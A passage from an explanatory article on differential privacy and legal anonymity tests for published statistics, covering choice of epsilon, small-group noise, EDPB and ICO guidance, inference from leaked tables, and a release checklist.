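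LinkedIn's system is the only interactive one on the list. Each answer uses an ε of 0.15, and an analyst who repeats a question on the same day gets the same answer. The monthly ε limit is 34.9 per analyst, so two analysts who share their answers have a combined limit of 69.8.

### Small groups and the choice of epsilon

Noise distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. Noise with a scale of 2 changes half of all counts by more than 1.4, which is 7 per cent of a count of 20 but less than 0.1 per cent of a count of 2,000.

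The added noise matters less for counts from a random sample, which are already uncertain. A sampled count of 20 typically varies by about 4.5 by chance, and the noise raises that to about 5.3. But if one person can affect 30 counts and the noise scale has to be 60, a count of 20 becomes useless. The publisher then has to merge small groups or publish fewer figures.

Critics of the 2020 census made this objection. Protivash and colleagues reply that any method of protecting confidentiality involves the same trade-off, because accurate answers to arbitrary questions allow reconstruction. This is a good argument for adding noise to detailed tables and interactive systems, but it doesn't show that a company needs noise to publish 20 broad percentages about a million people.

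A publisher cannot calculate which ε to choose. In Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, calls the decision to use it a policy matter, not a technical one. She says audiences still always ask first how to choose ε. The article describes a public registry in which companies and agencies report how they use differential privacy, so that others can learn from their choices. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, note that using differential privacy requires several such decisions, each of which can greatly affect privacy or accuracy.

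A company can advertise differential privacy while using an ε so large that the guarantee means almost nothing. At LinkedIn's monthly limit, one person's data could make a set of answers more than a million billion times as likely as it would be without that data. But outsiders can at least tell from a published ε how weak the guarantee is, which they can't do from a rounding rule.

Even experts can get the figure wrong. A random sample strengthens the guarantee if nobody knows who is in it. If the sample includes a share *q* of the people, ε falls to

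$$\ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right).$$

Ted found that a project sharing data from smart electricity meters had multiplied its ε of 6.8 by its sampling rate of 0.124 and reported 0.843. The formula gives 4.72. Multiplying is a reasonable shortcut only when ε is small.

### The legal tests of anonymity

European data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data, so companies need to know whether their statistics qualify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance in July 2026 and invited comments until October 30, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company can treat a release as anonymous if it passes three tests:

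- No combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from it.

Failing a test means that the company has to investigate further, not that the data is automatically personal.

The third test matters most for counts. One way to apply it is to compare what someone can infer from the release with what they could infer from a version made without the person's records. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison but covers every possible dataset and sets a numerical limit. Suppose an attacker knows that 39 of Anna's colleagues discussed a medical topic and that Anna is the only other person on the team who could have. A band of 40–49 fails the test, because without her records it would have been 30–39. If the attacker knew of 41 colleagues,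 the band would be the same with or without her.

In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team earning €480,000. Anyone with both the report and the published total can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, so the published total fails the test for those people but not for everyone else. Rounding both totals to the nearest €10,000 would still place the salary between €60,000 and €80,000. Rounding them to the nearest €50,000 would widen the range to between €0 and €100,000.

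The risk must be insignificant for every person in the data, though it need not be zero. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes friends, colleagues, rogue employees and criminals. The EDPB warns companies against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, although they can weigh the value of the information against the effort of getting it. Anthropic can therefore legitimately argue that planting conversations would take too much effort for the reward. That argument could weaken with time, since the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the effort attacks require.

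Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder". The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which has been under review since the law changed in June 2025, describes this person as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public records, and able to question people who know the target. For valuable data, publishers should consider attackers who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

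Anthropic based its threat model on this test but limited the attacker to information that any member of the public could get. The ICO also asks publishers to consider what intruders such as estranged partners and stalkers know from a personal relationship. An employee might recognize a colleague on long-term sick leave in a statistic about absences, even though a stranger couldn't.

The ICO doesn't count an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it is right. The EDPB asks whether an attacker could be confident enough to treat someone differently. Neither standard specifies which ε a publisher should choose. A 61 per cent chance of being right looks like a guess, but it is less clear how a regulator would see the 84 per cent chance that an attacker could reach with 20 answers.

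Both regulators advise publishers to repeat their assessments. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth. By then, the programme is smaller, and press coverage has given people more information and more reason to identify the participants.

### Assessing a leaked table

A leaked table can reveal information about people it doesn't include. Suppose a company publishes the number of chatbot users who discussed a medical topic as 0–9 for its legal team and 190–199 for all four teams. The legal team has six chatbot users, so its range reveals nothing. Then an internal table leaks, showing that the exact counts for the other three teams are 42, 117 and 28, which add up to 187. Since the total is at least 190, at least three of the six users in legal must have discussed a medical topic. If the company had published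 the exact total of 193, readers would know that all six had.

A company can check for this in five steps:

1. Find out what the leaked table counts, such as people or conversations, and which dates and sample it covers.
2. List every related figure that is already public, including old editions, and everything that outsiders know about the size of each group.
3. Write all the figures as upper and lower bounds, and use software to find the smallest and largest value that each sensitive count could have.
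4. Check whether any person or small group has the same sensitive value in every set of records that fits.
5. Treat the leaked table as public when preparing every later release.

The company should assume that anyone can get a table once it is online. According to the EDPB, such an incident can turn anonymous data back into personal data, and the company then has to consider whether it must notify regulators and the people affected.

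The original guarantee does not cover a leak of exact internal tables. Companies can reduce the damage in advance by making their internal tables from the same stored noisy counts as their public ones. A leak would then reveal only another version of those counts, so the guarantee would still hold.

### A checklist for three kinds of release

Publishers of a fixed release can check everything once, while those who publish repeatedly or answer questions have to keep track of what they have already revealed.

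| Check | Fixed release | Repeated release | Interactive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | Set the edges before counting, and build totals from the published bands | Keep the same edges and definitions | Add noise to every answer before converting it to a band |
| Small groups | Set a minimum number of people for groups and remainders, and withhold extra cells where needed | Also check the people who joined or left between editions | Compare noisy counts, not true ones, with the minimum |
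| Heavy users | Cap each person's total contribution | Apply the cap across editions | Apply the cap across questions |
| Noise | Use it for detailed tables, or if outsiders can add records | Set one total ε for the whole series | Always use it, and stop when the total ε runs out |
| Samples and timing | Keep the sample and its dates secret until publication | Draw a fresh sample for each edition | Store each answer and reuse it for equivalent questions |
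| Attack tests | Give testers the tables and what a colleague would know | Add all earlier editions | Let testers add records and pool their accounts |
| After a leak | Recheck the published tables | Recheck before the next edition | Stop answering until the check is complete |
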